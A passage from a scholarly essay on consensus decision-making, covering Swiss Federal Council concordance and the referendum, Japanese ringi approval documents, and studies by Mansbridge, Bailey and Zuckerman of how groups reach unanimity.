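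For the same reason, outsiders cannot check how often the Council votes. The nearest thing to direct observation is *A Theory of Political Decision Modes* (1980), for which Steiner and Dorff attended meetings of the Free Democrats, a party that had once held all seven seats on the Council. Some conflicts in these meetings ended in a vote, and others in what Steiner and Dorff called amicable agreement, a solution that the two sides worked out together. They also found non-decisions, in which the group raised a conflict and left it unresolved.

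About a third of the decisions Steiner and Dorff studied ended in a way they had not expected, which they named "decision by interpretation" and Urfalino calls apparent consensus. Whoever states the agreement chooses which remarks count, much as a Quaker clerk does, and a member who dislikes the summary has to decide on the spot whether to reopen the argument.

Steiner and Dorff's *Political Decision Making in Face-to-Face Groups* explains the choice among these modes by the strategy of the individuals present rather than by a fixed national habit. That strategy depends on such things as the structure of the group and the substance of the conflict. The proportions they found may not hold for the Federal Council, since members of one party in one canton have more in common than seven ministers from four parties. But the study shows that Swiss politicians often settled matters without a majority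 vote when they could have held one.

### Why give an opponent a seat?

A parliamentary majority can elect all seven councillors, and for decades the Radicals saw no reason to share the seats. In 1874, however, the revised constitution introduced the optional referendum. Opponents of a new law can now force a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and the law fails if most voters reject it. Amendments to the constitution go to a popular vote automatically.

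Steiner (2002) writes in *Consociational Theory and Switzerland* that the Radicals had pushed for the referendum because they expected citizens to support their progressive policies. The voters turned out to be more conservative. The Catholic Conservatives, the party of the cantons that had lost the civil war, could not win a majority in parliament, but they repeatedly defeated the majority's laws in referendums.

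In 1970 the Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart explained concordance as a result of the referendum. A majority whose laws can fail in a referendum has reason to bargain beforehand with anyone able to call and win one. If a group can do this often, the easiest way to deal with it is to bring it into the government, where it shares responsibility for the laws.

The first case was Josef Zemp, a Catholic Conservative. In December 1891 voters rejected the government's purchase of a major railway company, the councillor responsible resigned, and within two weeks parliament gave Zemp his seat. Swissinfo's *When political opposites govern together* recounts that Zemp then helped to nationalise the railways, a policy his party had fiercely opposed. Voters approved it in 1898. The Radicals got the nationalisation they wanted, and the Catholic Conservatives got a say in government that they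 were unlikely ever to win through elections.

The threat of a referendum is weaker than a veto, which may be why the arrangement has lasted. If a law is worth 100 to the parties behind it and a referendum would have a 40% chance of defeating it, they should be willing to give up as much as 40 to avoid the vote. Unlike the holdout over the shared road, a Swiss objector who demands too much faces a vote that she may lose after paying for the campaign.

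### Religion, language and war

The 1891 case fits Neidhart's argument because the Radicals still controlled parliament, so nothing there obliged them to give up a seat. Steiner accepts that the referendum was a motive but adds another, a loyalty to Switzerland that both parties shared. The Radicals had created the modern state, and the Catholic strongholds included the three mountain cantons where the old confederation began. Either motive would have led to Zemp's seat, so the seat alone isn't evidence for one over the other. The timing favours the referendum, since the shared loyalty was presumably there in 1848 and the Radicals gave up no seat for 43 years, although resentment from the civil war may also have taken a generation to fade.

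Neidhart's argument about referendums explains the inclusion of language minorities less well. The first Federal Council, elected in 1848, had one French speaker and one Italian speaker alongside five German speakers. The Radicals chose them 26 years before anyone could call a referendum on a law. Federalism also gave minorities power before 1874. In 1872 the Catholic cantons joined the French-speaking ones to defeat a centralising draft of the constitution, and the Radicals had to compromise to get the 1874 version through.

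The Radicals gave up the next seats partly out of fear of the left. The general strike of November 1918 gave them and the Catholic Conservatives a common opponent. At about the same time, the Radicals lost their majority in the larger chamber because of proportional elections. Steiner dates the Catholics' second seat to these years. Linder and Mueller date it to 1908, which would rule out the strike as a cause, but Giuseppe Motta was the only Catholic Conservative on the Council until Jean-Marie Musy joined him after the election of December 1919.

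The Social Democrats are the clearest test of Neidhart's theory. In 1935 they were the largest party in the National Council, the larger chamber, with 27% of its seats, and they had the same right to call referendums as other parties. Yet the other parties refused them a seat on the Federal Council until 1943. The referendum threat was unusually weak by then, because the Federal Council was governing under emergency powers and issued some 1,800 ordinances during the Second World War, none of them open to a referendum. The wish for national unity therefore explains the socialists' entry better than Neidhart's theory does.

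His argument fits 1959 better. In 1949, voters had approved a popular initiative that limited parliament's use of urgent laws to avoid referendums. The Social Democrats had left the government in 1953, after voters rejected the tax plan of their only councillor. When four of the seven seats fell vacant in 1959, the party returned with two.

Steiner's evidence suggests that the parties could share power before the old divisions had faded. He grew up in the 1940s and 1950s in a Protestant valley and remembers the neighbouring Catholic valley as dark, hostile and not a place to visit. A colleague from that valley remembered feeling the same about Steiner's. Catholics had their own trade unions, newspapers and sports clubs, and in religiously mixed cantons they went to Catholic bakers. By then the Catholic Conservatives had governed with the Radicals for sixty years. In 1973, when leaders on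 both sides agreed to remove the constitution's ban on Jesuit activity in churches and schools, only 55% of voters supported them. Religion later lost most of its importance in Swiss politics, which Steiner attributes partly to power-sharing and perhaps more to the general decline of religion in Western Europe.

Popular votes also do not produce inclusion everywhere. The canton of Bern held them too, but its German-speaking majority shared little power with the French speakers of the Jura, a region in its north. In 1947 a French speaker lost a senior post in the public works department on the grounds that the department was too important for a French speaker to run. A minority that cannot win a popular vote, even with allies, has little leverage over the majority. As in a Quaker separation, the dispute ended in a split. After a series of referendums, held at levels from the whole canton down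 to individual villages, the Jura's Catholic districts became a separate canton in 1979, while the Protestant districts next to Bern chose to stay.

Neidhart's argument explains the first seat better than it explains who gained seats later and when. The referendum may better explain why no majority has since taken all the seats back.

### Where a law collects its concessions

Giving opponents seats in government did not protect laws from challenge. In the 1930s interest groups, including some allied with the governing parties, challenged bills from all sides, and parliament resorted to passing urgent laws that were not subject to a referendum. After the Second World War the authorities formalised a way of dealing with opponents before a bill reaches parliament.

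Suppose the government wants to reform social insurance. The Federal Council can start by appointing a committee of experts, most of whom also represent a group with a stake in the reform, such as employers or trade unions. Each side says on what conditions it would support or fight the reform, and the sides make their first concessions. The ministry then writes a draft.

The next step is the consultation procedure, or *Vernehmlassung*. The ministry sends the draft to all 26 cantonal governments, the parties, the main economic associations and other groups it considers affected, and anyone else may reply. Officials read the replies, keep the parts of the draft with enough support, and try to leave no participant worse off than before. They can ignore an objection, so it carries more weight if it comes from a group that could win a referendum. If the reform goes ahead, it is sent to parliament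 with a report on what each group wanted.

Both chambers must pass the same text. Until the 1990s parliament often accepted the deals that interest groups had already made, but its standing committees now reopen more of them. Members know from the earlier stages which clauses were hard to agree on, and they look for a version that as many parties as possible can support. Opponents then have 100 days to collect signatures. They force a popular vote on fewer than 7% of the laws passed.

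This figure resembles the silence in a committee that Urfalino describes. A law takes effect unless its opponents collect 50,000 signatures, and those who don't try include people who dislike the law but expect to lose. Linder and Mueller take the figure as a sign that parliament is good at judging the risk of a referendum. It could also mean that bills that would have provoked one are dropped earlier, in consultation or before.

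When early bargaining fails, opponents can still win concessions by forcing a referendum. In February 2017 voters rejected a corporate tax reform after the left had forced a referendum. Parliament then combined new tax changes with about two billion francs a year for the state pension scheme, and two thirds of voters approved the package in May 2019. Tax and pensions had little to do with each other, but adding pensions let parliament offer something to people who had opposed the tax reform. Linder and Mueller warn that such packages may work less well as policy, since a measure with two aims may serve neither properly.

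Some objections cannot be settled with a concession. In 1977 the Federal Council proposed daylight saving time, which neighbouring countries were adopting. Farmers said their cows would give less milk, called a referendum and won. A compromise of half an hour would have helped nobody. Two years later parliament passed a new bill, and the farmers gave in because being out of step with the neighbouring countries' clocks had become a nuisance for everybody. Abortion was harder to settle. Neither side could win a majority, conservatives refused to let even individual cantons liberalise, and the deadlock lasted more than twenty years. In another country a new government might have ended it, but Swiss elections hardly change the government.

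The procedure also works best for people who can organise. A large company can threaten to leave the country, while consumers are numerous but hard to mobilise, and future workers cannot reply to a consultation. Linder and Mueller therefore ask whether the people who make a compromise also bear its burdens. Swiss women bore the burdens of many compromises on which they had no vote. In February 1959, ten months before the magic formula, an all-male electorate rejected women's suffrage, and did not accept it until 1971. As with the Quakers and slavery, wide agreement among members did little for the people they excluded.

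### The party that was too large to leave out

The greatest recent strain on concordance came from the SVP and its most prominent politician, Christoph Blocher. He became the party's de facto leader during the successful 1992 campaign against joining the European Economic Area. The SVP's share of the vote rose from 14.9% in 1995 to 22.5% in 1999, level with the Social Democrats, and Blocher demanded a second seat on the Federal Council.

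The Christian Democrats, whose seat was at risk, replied that a party should first hold its gains over two elections. They added that Swiss parliaments did not dismiss councillors who had made no serious mistake. Steiner notes that no councillor who stood for re-election in the twentieth century had lost a seat. Blocher then declared the system dead and called on the other centre-right parties to replace a Social Democrat with him. The Social Democrats threatened to give up their remaining seat and go into opposition.

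That threat worked. Leaders of the two centre parties argued that with the Social Democrats outside the government, there would be more strikes and referendums would block many of its bills. Blocher got 58 votes in the joint session, only seven more than his own party's 51 members there. Politicians give convenient reasons in public, but a century after Zemp joined the government, these leaders gave the same reason as Neidhart for keeping an opponent in it.

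In 2003 the SVP won 28% of the seats in the National Council, and parliament elected Blocher in place of Ruth Metzler, a sitting Christian Democrat. In office he continued to act as the SVP's informal leader, which the other parties saw as a betrayal of concordance. In December 2007 the Social Democrats, Christian Democrats and Greens replaced him with a more moderate SVP politician, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf. The SVP expelled both of its Federal Councillors from its parliamentary group and declared "fundamental opposition".

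Neidhart's argument implies that this should have hurt the other parties, because the country's largest party was now outside the government and could challenge every law by referendum. Instead, the SVP gave up opposition after a year. When its other former councillor resigned in late 2008, it claimed the vacant seat, at first nominating Blocher again. Parliament elected Ueli Maurer, a former party leader, by 122 votes to 121 for a more moderate member of the party.

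Church and Vatter, in *Opposition in Consensual Switzerland*, conclude from such attempts that Swiss parties can really oppose the government only case by case. The SVP had little to gain from leaving, since governing parties can also call referendums and the SVP had often opposed its partners while it was in the Council. In opposition, it still needed a majority of voters to win each referendum. A seat in government therefore gives a party a say in drafting laws, and something to lose by leaving, but it restrains the party less than Neidhart's argument might suggest.

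The SVP got its second seat back in December 2015, when Guy Parmelin replaced Widmer-Schlumpf, and the division returned to 2-2-2-1.

### Together in government, apart in parliament

In the 1970s the four governing parties agreed in more than half of parliament's votes, according to Swissinfo. In an article written after September 2017, it described such agreement as the exception. The Social Democrats and above all the SVP now regularly oppose the government's position, even though they are part of the government.

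Linder and Mueller attribute part of the change to the recession of the 1970s. Until then, economic growth gave parliament more to distribute each year, so it could satisfy one group without taking from another. Afterwards, one group's gain in social insurance or health care was more often another's loss. Concordance in government did not guarantee concordance in parliament even in the 1980s, when the three centre-right parties regularly outvoted the left on public finance, energy and the environment while all four parties continued to govern together.

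Parliament has continued to reach decisions despite less agreement. Linder and Mueller report a study of about 8,000 National Council decisions between 1995 and 2004, which found that parliament very rarely failed to decide on a government proposal. The winning side changed from one issue to the next. The Christian Democrats and Radicals won most often, partly because objections from the left and the right frequently cancelled each other out. The SVP set much of the public debate but had less influence on the results.

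The parties have protected the distribution of government seats more carefully than their agreement on laws. In December 2023 the Greens challenged one of the Radicals' two seats and fell well short. The Centre had won almost as many votes as the Radicals but declined to claim the seat, out of "respect for the institutions". The Social Democrats needed right-wing votes to keep the seat one of their councillors was leaving. Parliament would fill that seat last, so the SVP and the Radicals could punish them if they supported the Greens. Peter reports that the Greens accused the Social Democrats of selling out to a "power cartel", and that about a quarter of voters had no party in the government.

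The next general election is in 2027. Swissinfo's *The Swiss People's Party is not coveting a third seat in government* reports that in January 2026 the SVP's campaign director, Manuel Strupler, said the party would keep to the current formula and was not seeking a third seat. A poll the previous autumn had put the party at 30.4%. Under the method used to allocate seats in the National Council, the party could already have claimed a third government seat in 2023.

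## Is Japanese ringi a consensus rule or a record of approval?

Japanese companies and ministries use ringi to consult their own departments before a decision, much as Swiss ministries consult outside groups before a bill reaches parliament. Someone in the lower or middle ranks writes the proposal, and managers stamp it with their seals as it circulates. Everyone who might have objected has stamped it by the time it reaches the person who can approve it.

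Ringi looks like a consensus rule, but many of the scholars who met on Maui in January 1973 thought some Western writers had misread it when they concluded that juniors ran Japanese organisations and that nobody had clear authority. *Modern Japanese Organization and Decision-Making* (Vogel, 1985) collects the scholars' papers and the testimony of a former senior official. They describe Japan after more than a decade of very fast growth, so some of what they saw may have changed.

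### From draft to approval

Suppose a company is losing export sales because a major product's specifications don't suit foreign buyers, and a manager on the export side thinks the company should remodel part of its plant. This case comes from a text by the Japan External Trade Organization, a government body that promotes trade, which Reshef reproduces in *Decision Making in Japanese Organizations*.

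Before drafting a proposal, the manager asks the production and finance departments what they would accept, and may change the plan as a result. The Japanese call this nemawashi, a gardener's word for digging around a large tree and trimming its roots before moving it. The business professor Kazuo Noda writes that the drafter takes the most trouble over the people whose consent looks hardest to get, and that winning them over often settles the matter. If they refuse, he can drop the idea before putting anything on paper.

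In large companies, a section chief then usually starts the document, according to Noda. In the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the drafter usually ranked lower, according to Yoshihisa Ojimi, who had held the ministry's top career post. If the plan needs a director's approval, the division gives the document to the company's administrative section, which routes it to the other divisions concerned. After they revise and approve it, it goes to the directors and then back to the division that wrote it. Noda says a document often has more than twenty seals when it reaches the president.

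A seal is often only weak evidence of support. Vogel writes that a section's approval generally means the document is unimportant or does not intrude on the section's own work. The historian Albert Craig spent several months visiting Japanese government offices for his contribution. Some officials held that a seal from an office on the margins of a matter meant only that it had seen the document and not objected. This is very close to the silence Urfalino describes in committees.

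A manager may not have read what he stamps. Imai Kazuo, a former bureau chief in the Finance Ministry, wrote that as head of a small local office he once used his seal 8,000 times in a day, which would be once every four and a half seconds for ten hours. Most of the officials Craig talked to thought critics exaggerated this "blind seal" problem, because managers pick out the important papers and read them.

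A manager who dislikes a document can send it back. The drafter then has to renegotiate with everyone concerned and circulate a new version. In a ministry, a manager can also revise the text himself and put his stamp on the change.

An official who thinks that others have slighted his office, perhaps by leaving him out of a meeting, can also delay the document by saying that he wants to research the matter or is very busy. Imai compared this to the power to issue visas. Craig found that it had little effect on an important proposal that the other offices had already settled. A superior can order the official to stamp the document, or the drafter can carry it from desk to desk, bowing and waiting at each one, and few officials hold out for long.

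In one story, a reluctant official stamps his seal upside down. If true, this would be the equivalent of a Quaker asking the clerk to minute him as opposed. Ojimi told the conference that he had never seen anything like it and thought the story apocryphal. He had risen through MITI, so he would probably have seen the custom if it were common, although he could speak for only one ministry.

Officials settle most matters alone, within their own jurisdiction and without ringi. Organisations keep sensitive questions such as personnel out of ringi, and they usually discuss general strategy in meetings. Ringi is mainly for complicated matters that need several departments to cooperate, though offices also use it for trivial ones.

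### Where did the practice come from?

Noda writes that large Japanese organisations already used ringi widely before the Second World War. The evidence for earlier periods is thinner. Craig cites a text from the 1730s, Kani Yosai's *On Serving One's Lord*, which recommends that lower officials write rough drafts and higher officials polish them. Ringi divides work the same way, but so have a great many bureaucracies, and the advice does not mention circulating a document for seals.

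Companies may have developed ringi themselves, though the usual account is that they took it over from government offices. That account is plausible because officials had prestige, and until the 1920s they earned more than company managers with the same education. But prestige only gave companies a reason to copy, and any large firm with many departments needs some way to show that each has seen a plan. According to Vogel, ringi is often much the same as the clearance system in the US government, which nobody thinks was copied from Japan.

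The Japanese village is a tempting place to look for the roots of ringi. Kurita (1990), in *The Culture of the Meeting*, retells Tsuneichi Miyamoto's account of asking a village on the island of Tsushima to lend him old documents. The village meeting took up his request in the morning and had not decided by three in the afternoon. The villagers noted that there was no precedent, moved on to other business, and came back to it. One man remembered a relative who had borrowed a family's papers, never returned them, and begun to act as though his family were the oldest in the village. Eventually an old man proposed agreeing, the chief read out a written agreement, and everybody voiced approval.

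The mood of a village meeting may resemble that of a long round of nemawashi, but ringi has a different structure. The village meeting was itself the body that decided, and the villagers went on until they found a settlement that all of them could accept. A ringi document goes up to somebody who can decide even if the others are not content. Other office customs that look ancient have turned out to be recent. Vogel traces lifetime employment, which outsiders have explained as a survival of tradition, to the shortage of skilled labour after the First World War and to later pressure from unions. The resemblance between ringi and village meetings is not enough to show that one came from the other.

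### Who shapes an important decision?

Kiyoaki Tsuji gives the classic statement of the bottom-up view in *Decision-Making in the Japanese Government*, his study of the ministries. He describes a system in which proposals rise from below and responsibility is spread so widely that it is hard to tell who holds it. His opinion carried weight, since Agata, Inatsugu and Shiroyama, in *Public Administration in Japan*, count him among the most important founders of Japanese public administration as a discipline.

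Former officials tell stories that support him, and they like to quote a saying that the original draft is in "a 70 percent position of strength". Masuda Yoneji, who ran a section in the Ministry of Labour, stamped documents unread for two or three years, then began making small changes to them. His assistant piled the section's ledgers on his desk and told him to handle them all himself, so Masuda gave in and went back to stamping.

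Ojimi told the conference nearly the opposite. He said that on important matters, people decide before anyone writes the document, which then records the decision and informs the rest of the organisation. His staff thought of ringi documents as office equipment, like pencils and paper. When he became MITI's administrative vice-minister in 1969, he announced that he wanted a new trade and industry policy for the 1970s, a system for the information industry and a revision of the patent laws. His subordinates finished the new policy a month before he resigned in 1971.

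The leaders may settle a question first, often in a meeting, and the lower ranks then write it up as a proposal. Vogel and Noda both report that this is common enough to have a name, *ato ringi*, or after-the-fact ringi. Someone with only the paperwork could not tell it from a real initiative by a junior, because both produce a draft from below, a row of seals and an approval at the top.

Ojimi was confident that subordinates never acted against their superiors' intentions. But he was himself the superior, and a boss whose staff steer him well is unlikely to notice. Masuda did notice, but only because he had tried to take back some control.

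Craig reconciles the two accounts by distinguishing the kinds of power they describe. Masuda's assistant controlled forms, files and routine, much as a long-serving secretary does in a university department, but he did not make labour policy. Young career officials helped to make policy because the ministry recruited them to do so and let them draft bills almost from the start. But junior officials laughed when Craig asked whether they dictated policy.

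The most serious example that critics give is the group of middle-ranking officers who drafted Japan's strategy before the Pacific War. Craig replies that drafting strategy was their job, and that they got as far as they did only because the generals and admirals were divided. A former junior officer in the Supreme Command described a process of testing and compromise in which superiors could get their way on any one point, but not on every point. Someone who drafts many details can therefore have considerable influence, even if superiors could overrule any one of them.

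Noda found much the same mixture in companies. Japanese law provides for boards of directors to decide by majority vote, but they almost never voted. Instead they reached what he calls "complete consensus", in which all the directors agreed to support a plan even if only one of them had thought of it. Nearly all the directors were also managers whom the president had promoted. On a matter affecting one department, the director who had come up through that department usually prevailed. On larger matters the president's opinion tended to dominate. A former president who stayed on as chairman might also influence his successor.

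Noda also writes that a president's approval of a ringi document is nearly always a formality. This doesn't show how much power he has, because the drafters know what he wants and he appointed the directors who stamped the document before it reached him.

The documents cannot settle whether ringi is a consensus rule or a record of approval, so it makes sense to ask the people involved. For *Top-Level Decision Making*, Ohtsu and Imanari (1999) interviewed company directors and more senior executives who had taken part in top-level decisions, to learn how they used ringi and whether people in different positions shared the power to decide. Such interviews can reveal the conversations that came before the paperwork. But directors have the same reason as Ojimi to remember themselves as having decided, so it would help to interview the section chiefs who wrote the drafts as well.

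Tsuji's complaint about responsibility has held up better than the idea that juniors make the decisions. Some officials told Craig that collective responsibility was no responsibility at all, while others insisted that the section chief bore most of it and his bureau chief a share. Noda explains that Japanese companies do not assign blame according to who made the decision. After a bad failure, the president might take responsibility for a decision that everyone had made, or a junior director who had no real influence on it might have to resign. This protects group solidarity but leaves it unclear whose judgment was at fault.

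### Slow to decide, quick to act?

A familiar defence of ringi is that an organisation makes up the time it loses in deciding when it carries out the decision. According to the text that Reshef reproduces, everyone who will have to do the work cooperates because they have at least had a hearing, whereas people who were never asked may delay or sabotage a quick decision. Vogel also reports that people are more willing to carry out a decision once a consensus exists. Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes measurements of the time taken.

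Suppose one company decides on a plan in a month, then takes eight more to carry it out because its production department resists. Another discusses its plan for four months and carries it out in five more. Both finish after nine months, so the second company has only moved the delay to before the decision. To show that consultation saves time, researchers would have to measure how long both deciding and carrying out the decision take for similar projects in companies that consult and companies that don't.

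Even then the comparison would be difficult. Departments may start preparing for a plan while its drafter is still consulting them, so the work looks faster if it is timed from formal approval. Consultation also weeds out the proposals that would have met the most resistance, and the remaining ones would have been easier to carry out anyway.

More recent work repeats the claim without testing it in this way. Nguyen (2018), in *Transferability of Consensus Decision-Making Practice from a Japanese Multinational Corporation*, studies a Japanese company and its subsidiary in Hanoi, and treats smooth execution as a known benefit. The subsidiary had adopted the head office's procedure almost unchanged, adding only a further round of nemawashi and a report on completion. Companies evidently think the procedure is worth having abroad, but a study of one firm cannot show whether it is faster than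 the alternatives.

The nearest thing to a test began in the mid-1950s, when many Japanese firms began reforming along American lines. Ringi was a main target because it took too long and obscured who was responsible. The firms tried to write down the authority of each administrative job so that individuals could make decisions. Noda reports that this proved nearly impossible, and that by the late 1960s the companies that had abolished ringi had had to bring it back.

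These firms were in competitive markets, so their return to ringi deserves more weight than the claims of a management textbook. But Noda attributes the failure to lifetime employment, promotion by seniority and the habit of deciding in groups. American-style job descriptions didn't fit the way these companies hired and promoted people. That is a reason to think ringi suited them, but it doesn't show whether ringi helped them decide quickly.

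The time may be spent mainly on the talks and meetings before the document circulates, rather than on circulating it. Craig was not sure that Japanese decisions were slower than other people's, but he attributed any slowness to these earlier discussions. When time is short, organisations cut them back. In Reshef's text, the president and the board make decisions in a crisis. Ojimi explained that some highly secret matters never reached MITI's usual meetings. When a decision cannot wait, after-the-fact ringi allows organisations to complete the paperwork later.

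Taking shortcuts is harder when the offices concerned belong to different organisations. During the Second World War, Ayukawa Gisuke, a powerful industrialist in charge of heavy industry in Manchuria, had to bring his yearly plan to Tokyo. He spent more than a month visiting each ministry in the proper order, whenever its bureau chiefs could see him, and giving the same explanation dozens of times.

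### Ringi in 2026

Offices have been replacing paper seals with electronic approval, so the drafter no longer has to walk from desk to desk. If Craig was right that the time goes into talking to people who might object, this will not speed up decisions much. Electronic approval does make it easier to approve proposals without reading them.

Software companies now also offer help with drafting. Mynavi News reported that on 2 October Hitachi Solutions West Japan launched a generative AI service for banks. It mainly answers employees' questions about the bank's internal rules and shows the clauses it relied on, but the company also expects staff to use its chat tool to write and correct ringi documents. One financial institution tested the question-answering part and judged its answers about as good as those of its own central back office. The vendor is counting on banks to keep writing ringi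 documents, but the launch doesn't show how many of them will use AI to do it.

If such tools catch on, drafts will take less work to produce, but managers will have no more time to read them. Imai's 8,000 stamps date from when somebody had to write each document by hand or have it typed. A busy section chief may also find a longer, more fluent draft harder to argue with. That would strengthen the 70 percent position, though it would no longer be obvious who held it.

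The ministries have changed more than their paperwork. Craig described them as closed bodies that political leaders hardly penetrated, and warned that this depended on one party staying in power. Agata and colleagues include an account of how the prime minister has since gained control over the promotion of senior officials. Officials whose next post depends on the prime minister's office have good reason to find out what it wants before they let anyone start a draft.

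### Could anyone in the chain say no?

Within a single company or ministry, only the person who gives final approval has a real veto. Everyone below can object, amend or delay, but a determined superior can overrule them. By the definitions used for Quakers and committees, ringi is therefore a record of approval rather than a consensus rule. Any consensus has usually formed in the talks beforehand.

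Delay can still kill a proposal if there is a deadline. MITI drew up its new policies between June and August, when it sent its budget request to the Finance Ministry, and a plan that missed the date generally had to wait a year. An official who held a document through July could do a lot of damage without ever refusing it. Craig also mentions a permanent lower official in MITI, known as "Emperor So-and-so", who reputedly could block a request even when the minister favoured it. Such officials presumably found it easiest to block requests that no superior cared enough to rescue.

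Meetings gave an opponent another way to hold out. Offices normally settled their differences in private, because an open defeat would mark somebody as a loser and hurt the group's solidarity. An office could take advantage of this by denouncing a measure at the start of a meeting, which forced the others to compromise or humiliate it. This is the holdout from Buchanan and Tullock's theory, except that the office threatened embarrassment instead of withholding a signature. Craig says that offices used the tactic infrequently, presumably because repeating it would weaken it and cause resentment.

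The vetoes were more real between ministries, because two bureau chiefs in different ministries had no common superior below the cabinet. A bill that cost money needed the Finance Ministry's approval, and no vice-minister elsewhere could order the Finance Ministry to give it. Noda thought that a company's labour union also had a real veto, though it never put its seal on the document. Even top management could not carry out a decision that the union opposed, so the executive in charge usually went to see the union first.

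## How much do shared values and small stakes explain?

A manager who stamps a ringi document may want the plan to go ahead, may dislike it but care more about getting on with the department that wrote it, or may think it too minor to argue about. The seal looks the same in all three cases, and so does a Quaker's silence while the clerk reads a minute.

People who attribute consensus to "shared values" often confuse wanting the same things with caring about the group. These two motives should lead people to behave differently once a divisive question comes up.

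### When a divisive question arrives

Members who want the same things disagree only about facts and methods, so discussion should settle most of their differences. But they get little practice at losing, so if their aims ever conflict, they would probably quarrel badly or split.

Members who want different things but care about the group should say they oppose a proposal, let it pass, and help carry it out. They can keep doing this until a question matters more to one of them than the group does.

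If consensus lasts because the matters are too minor to fight over, it should hold for routine business and fail at the first serious dispute. Members would then vote, hand the question to somebody else or leave it unresolved.

Suppose a proposal would leave one member 10 worse off and each of the other four 5 better off. If she values the others' gains at half the rate of her own, their total gain of 20 is worth 10 to her, and she is just willing to let the proposal pass. The same is true if every figure is 100 times larger. Now suppose she cares only about herself, but dislikes objecting as much as she would dislike losing 15. She lets the small proposal pass, because she would lose only 10, and blocks the large one, because she would lose 1,000. She would do the same if she didn't mind objecting but thought that a block would damage the group, and her place in it was worth 200 to her.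 Routine decisions therefore can't show why members agree, and large disputes are better evidence.

### A Vermont town and a crisis centre

In the late 1960s, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge belonged to several small groups that tried to govern themselves as equals. Each eventually fell into disarray over quarrels about inequality. Her friends blamed individual personalities and, ultimately, capitalism. Mansbridge suspected that the fault often lay in how the groups were organised, and she looked for the most successful groups of this kind she could find.

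Mansbridge (1983), in *Beyond Adversary Democracy*, studied a Vermont town with 350 adult residents and an urban crisis centre whose 41 paid employees had deposed its founders, under the names Selby and Helpline. Selby governed itself through a town meeting, while Helpline's staff believed in deciding by consensus. Mansbridge observed both, read their documents, handed out questionnaires and interviewed more than a hundred members.

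Mansbridge distinguishes two kinds of democracy. Adversary democracy assumes that citizens' interests conflict, so it gives each citizen one vote and lets the majority win. Unitary democracy assumes that citizens have a common interest. They meet face to face, treat one another as equals and reason together until they agree on the best answer.

Equal power matters much less in a unitary democracy. If a powerful member wants what you want, she will look after your interests while looking after her own. By this argument, Quakers lose little by deferring to a weighty Friend, as long as she really does share their interests. If she doesn't, deferring harms their interests, and they have no vote to defend themselves with.

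According to the book's excerpts on the Context Institute's website, groups with many common interests often develop norms that make it awkward even to suggest that members' interests might differ. When interests do differ, such a group either keeps the status quo or pushes the minority into going along and doesn't admit it.

Selby and Helpline had largely common interests, but inequality in them followed class, gender, race and length of residence, and fear of conflict biased decisions, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Jane J. Mansbridge*, which summarises her books. People who dread arguing in public tend to keep their objections to themselves. If newcomers and poorer residents dread it most, an observer at the meeting will hear agreement among those who feel secure enough to talk, and may mistake it for agreement in the whole town.

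Mansbridge chose Selby and Helpline because they worked, so they can show that common interests go with successful consensus, but not that failed groups lacked common interests. Members of her own earlier groups shared political ideals and still quarrelled, which the simple version of the theory does not easily explain. Mansbridge thinks their experience of adversary politics made them afraid to give anyone the lead, although their common interests would have made it fairly safe. So people can share values without being able to tell when it is safe to rely on those values.

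### Councils with a public to face

In "Decisions by Consensus in Councils and Committees" (1965), the anthropologist F. G. Bailey, who had studied villages in India, sought to explain consensus by a council's position instead of its members' outlook. He thought councils anywhere would lean towards consensus in the right circumstances, whereas observers had often treated consensus in Indian village councils as an old tradition or a trait of village character. Ward (1975), in *Councils in Action*, cites the essay alongside studies of villages in China and Japan.

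He distinguished elite councils from arena councils. Members of an elite council see themselves as a ruling group, and the division that matters most to them is between the council and its public, so they have a reason to keep their quarrels private. In an arena council, members represent rival sections of the public and have to answer to them afterwards. This makes it hard for members to give way, and the council is more likely to vote.

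Bailey also argued that whether a council seeks consensus depends partly on its task. If members have to carry out their own decisions and can't force anyone to help, outvoting a few of them gains little, because the losers can do nothing. A council that sets policy for others to carry out can more easily tolerate a resentful minority. Dealing with outsiders also encourages members to agree, since a divided council bargains badly.

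Bailey's distinctions fit the Swiss case well. The Federal Council resembles an elite council, while parliament is an arena in which the parties perform for their voters. The distinctions also fit Quaker meetings, which depend on volunteers to carry out their decisions. Officials within a Japanese ministry could unite against politicians and other ministries, but in dealings between ministries each bureau chief answered to his own office.

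These institutions can last without deeply shared values, as long as their members have more to lose from outsiders, or from each other's refusal to work, than from the decision they are making.

### Agreement because there was no police force

In 1692 the English crown replaced the charter of colonial Massachusetts and installed a royal governor, so the settlers could no longer rely on a government of their own in Boston to keep the peace. Each town had to keep order itself, with few means of compelling anyone and little wish to use them. The historian Michael Zuckerman, who read thousands of pages of petitions as well as the towns' published records, argues in *Mirage of Democracy* (2019) that the towns worked hard for near-unanimity in their meetings because they could not make a losing minority obey.

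These towns had two or three hundred families, too many people to plausibly agree by chance. The meeting helped produce the agreement. A man who had taken part in a decision was morally bound by it, and his neighbours could shame him if he went back on it. Disputes occurred, but townspeople did not accept lasting opposition as legitimate.

The towns also chose carefully whose agreement to seek. Douglas began with only five legally qualified voters and refused to be bound by them alone. Mendon let unqualified men vote in the hope of "preserving peace and unity amongst ourselves". During a bitter election in 1750, Needham held a vote on whether every man should be allowed to vote, and let every man take part in it. But women had no vote, and the property rule mostly kept out tenants and the sons of voters. Zuckerman argues that landlords and fathers could already make these men comply, so the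 town didn't need their consent.

In Mansbridge's unitary democracy, consensus grows out of a common interest, but in Zuckerman's towns the need for consensus came before the sameness. Beerbohm's *Jane Mansbridge, Beyond Adversary Democracy* (2022) distinguishes rules of order that regulate a group's existing conflicts from rules that create new ways for members to relate as equals. Beerbohm reads Mansbridge's cases as proof that the second kind is possible. Zuckerman's towns suggest that people can also learn from such rules to keep quiet about their differences.

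### Who belongs

A group can also come to share values because of who joins and who leaves. Suppose a meeting has 20 members, of whom 18 each accept a typical proposal with probability 0.99 and two with probability 0.6. The average probability is about 95%, but if members decide independently, all 20 accept a proposal 30% of the time. If the two doubters leave, the remaining 18 all accept 83% of the time, even though nobody has changed her mind. They could easily conclude that they have become better at reaching unity.

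Quakers have done a good deal to sort themselves by shared values, disowning slaveholders in the eighteenth century and later separating over theology and sexuality. They are less strict about ordinary membership. Sheeran complains that many monthly meetings list everyone who has not explicitly asked to leave, including people who do little more than inquire now and then about "grandfather's grave". These people rarely attend business meetings, so they rarely affect decisions. Attendance is a stricter filter than membership, and it favors people with patience and free evenings as well as shared beliefs.

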